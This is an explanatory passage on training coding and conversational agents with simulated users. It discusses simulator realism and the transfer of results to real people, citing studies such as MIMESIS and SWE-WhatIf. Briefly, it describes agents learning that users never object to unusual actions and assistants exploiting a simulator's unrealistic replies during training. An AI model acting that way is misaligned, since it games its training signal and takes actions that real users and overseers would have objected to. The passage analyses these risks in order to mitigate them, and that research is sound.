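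*SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which tests simulated users of coding agents, describes the closest parallel to a driver who is predicted to yield but doesn't. One existing simulator relied on messages from recorded sessions. When the agent did something that wasn't in the recording, the simulator had no suitable message, so it mostly accepted the action or told the agent to continue. A real user might have objected. An agent trained with this simulator could learn that users don't object to unusual actions, just as a planner can learn from recordings of careful drivers that moving over makes other drivers yield.

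Better simulators seem to help. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated user on human conversations and on 13 kinds of realistic behaviour, such as refusing to clarify a request. When tested with nine unfamiliar simulated users, agents trained with this simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. The test users were also models, so the result shows that the agents didn't depend on one simulator's habits, but it doesn't show how well they would work with people.

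Making the simulated user more difficult isn't enough. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports on agents trained with users who leave out information. In one test, these agents' success rate fell less than other agents' when the user became less forthcoming, but only because they had done worse with the forthcoming user.

Performance with simulated users can carry over to real people. A survey, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), reports that tests with people confirmed the gains from UserRL, a 2025 system for training agents with simulated users. *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) describes an agent that asks a user which object to find. It succeeded in 29 of 50 tasks with a simulated user and 27 of 50 with a real one, even though the real user's replies averaged 4.3 words and the simulated user's 30.2. The user in that task mainly has to identify an object, so errors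 about how people respond are less likely to matter than in a long conversation about a piece of writing.

Even a simulator trained on real messages can fail as the assistant changes. Suh and colleagues warn that training may steer conversations into situations the simulator has never seen, where the assistant can exploit the simulator's unrealistic replies. They suggest starting each practice conversation partway through a real one and simulating only a few turns, so that errors have less time to build up. They also suggest estimating the simulator's uncertainty, or periodically retraining it on new conversations between people and the latest assistant. However, if the assistant practises only one or two turns ahead, it may never learn to ask a question whose benefit comes later.
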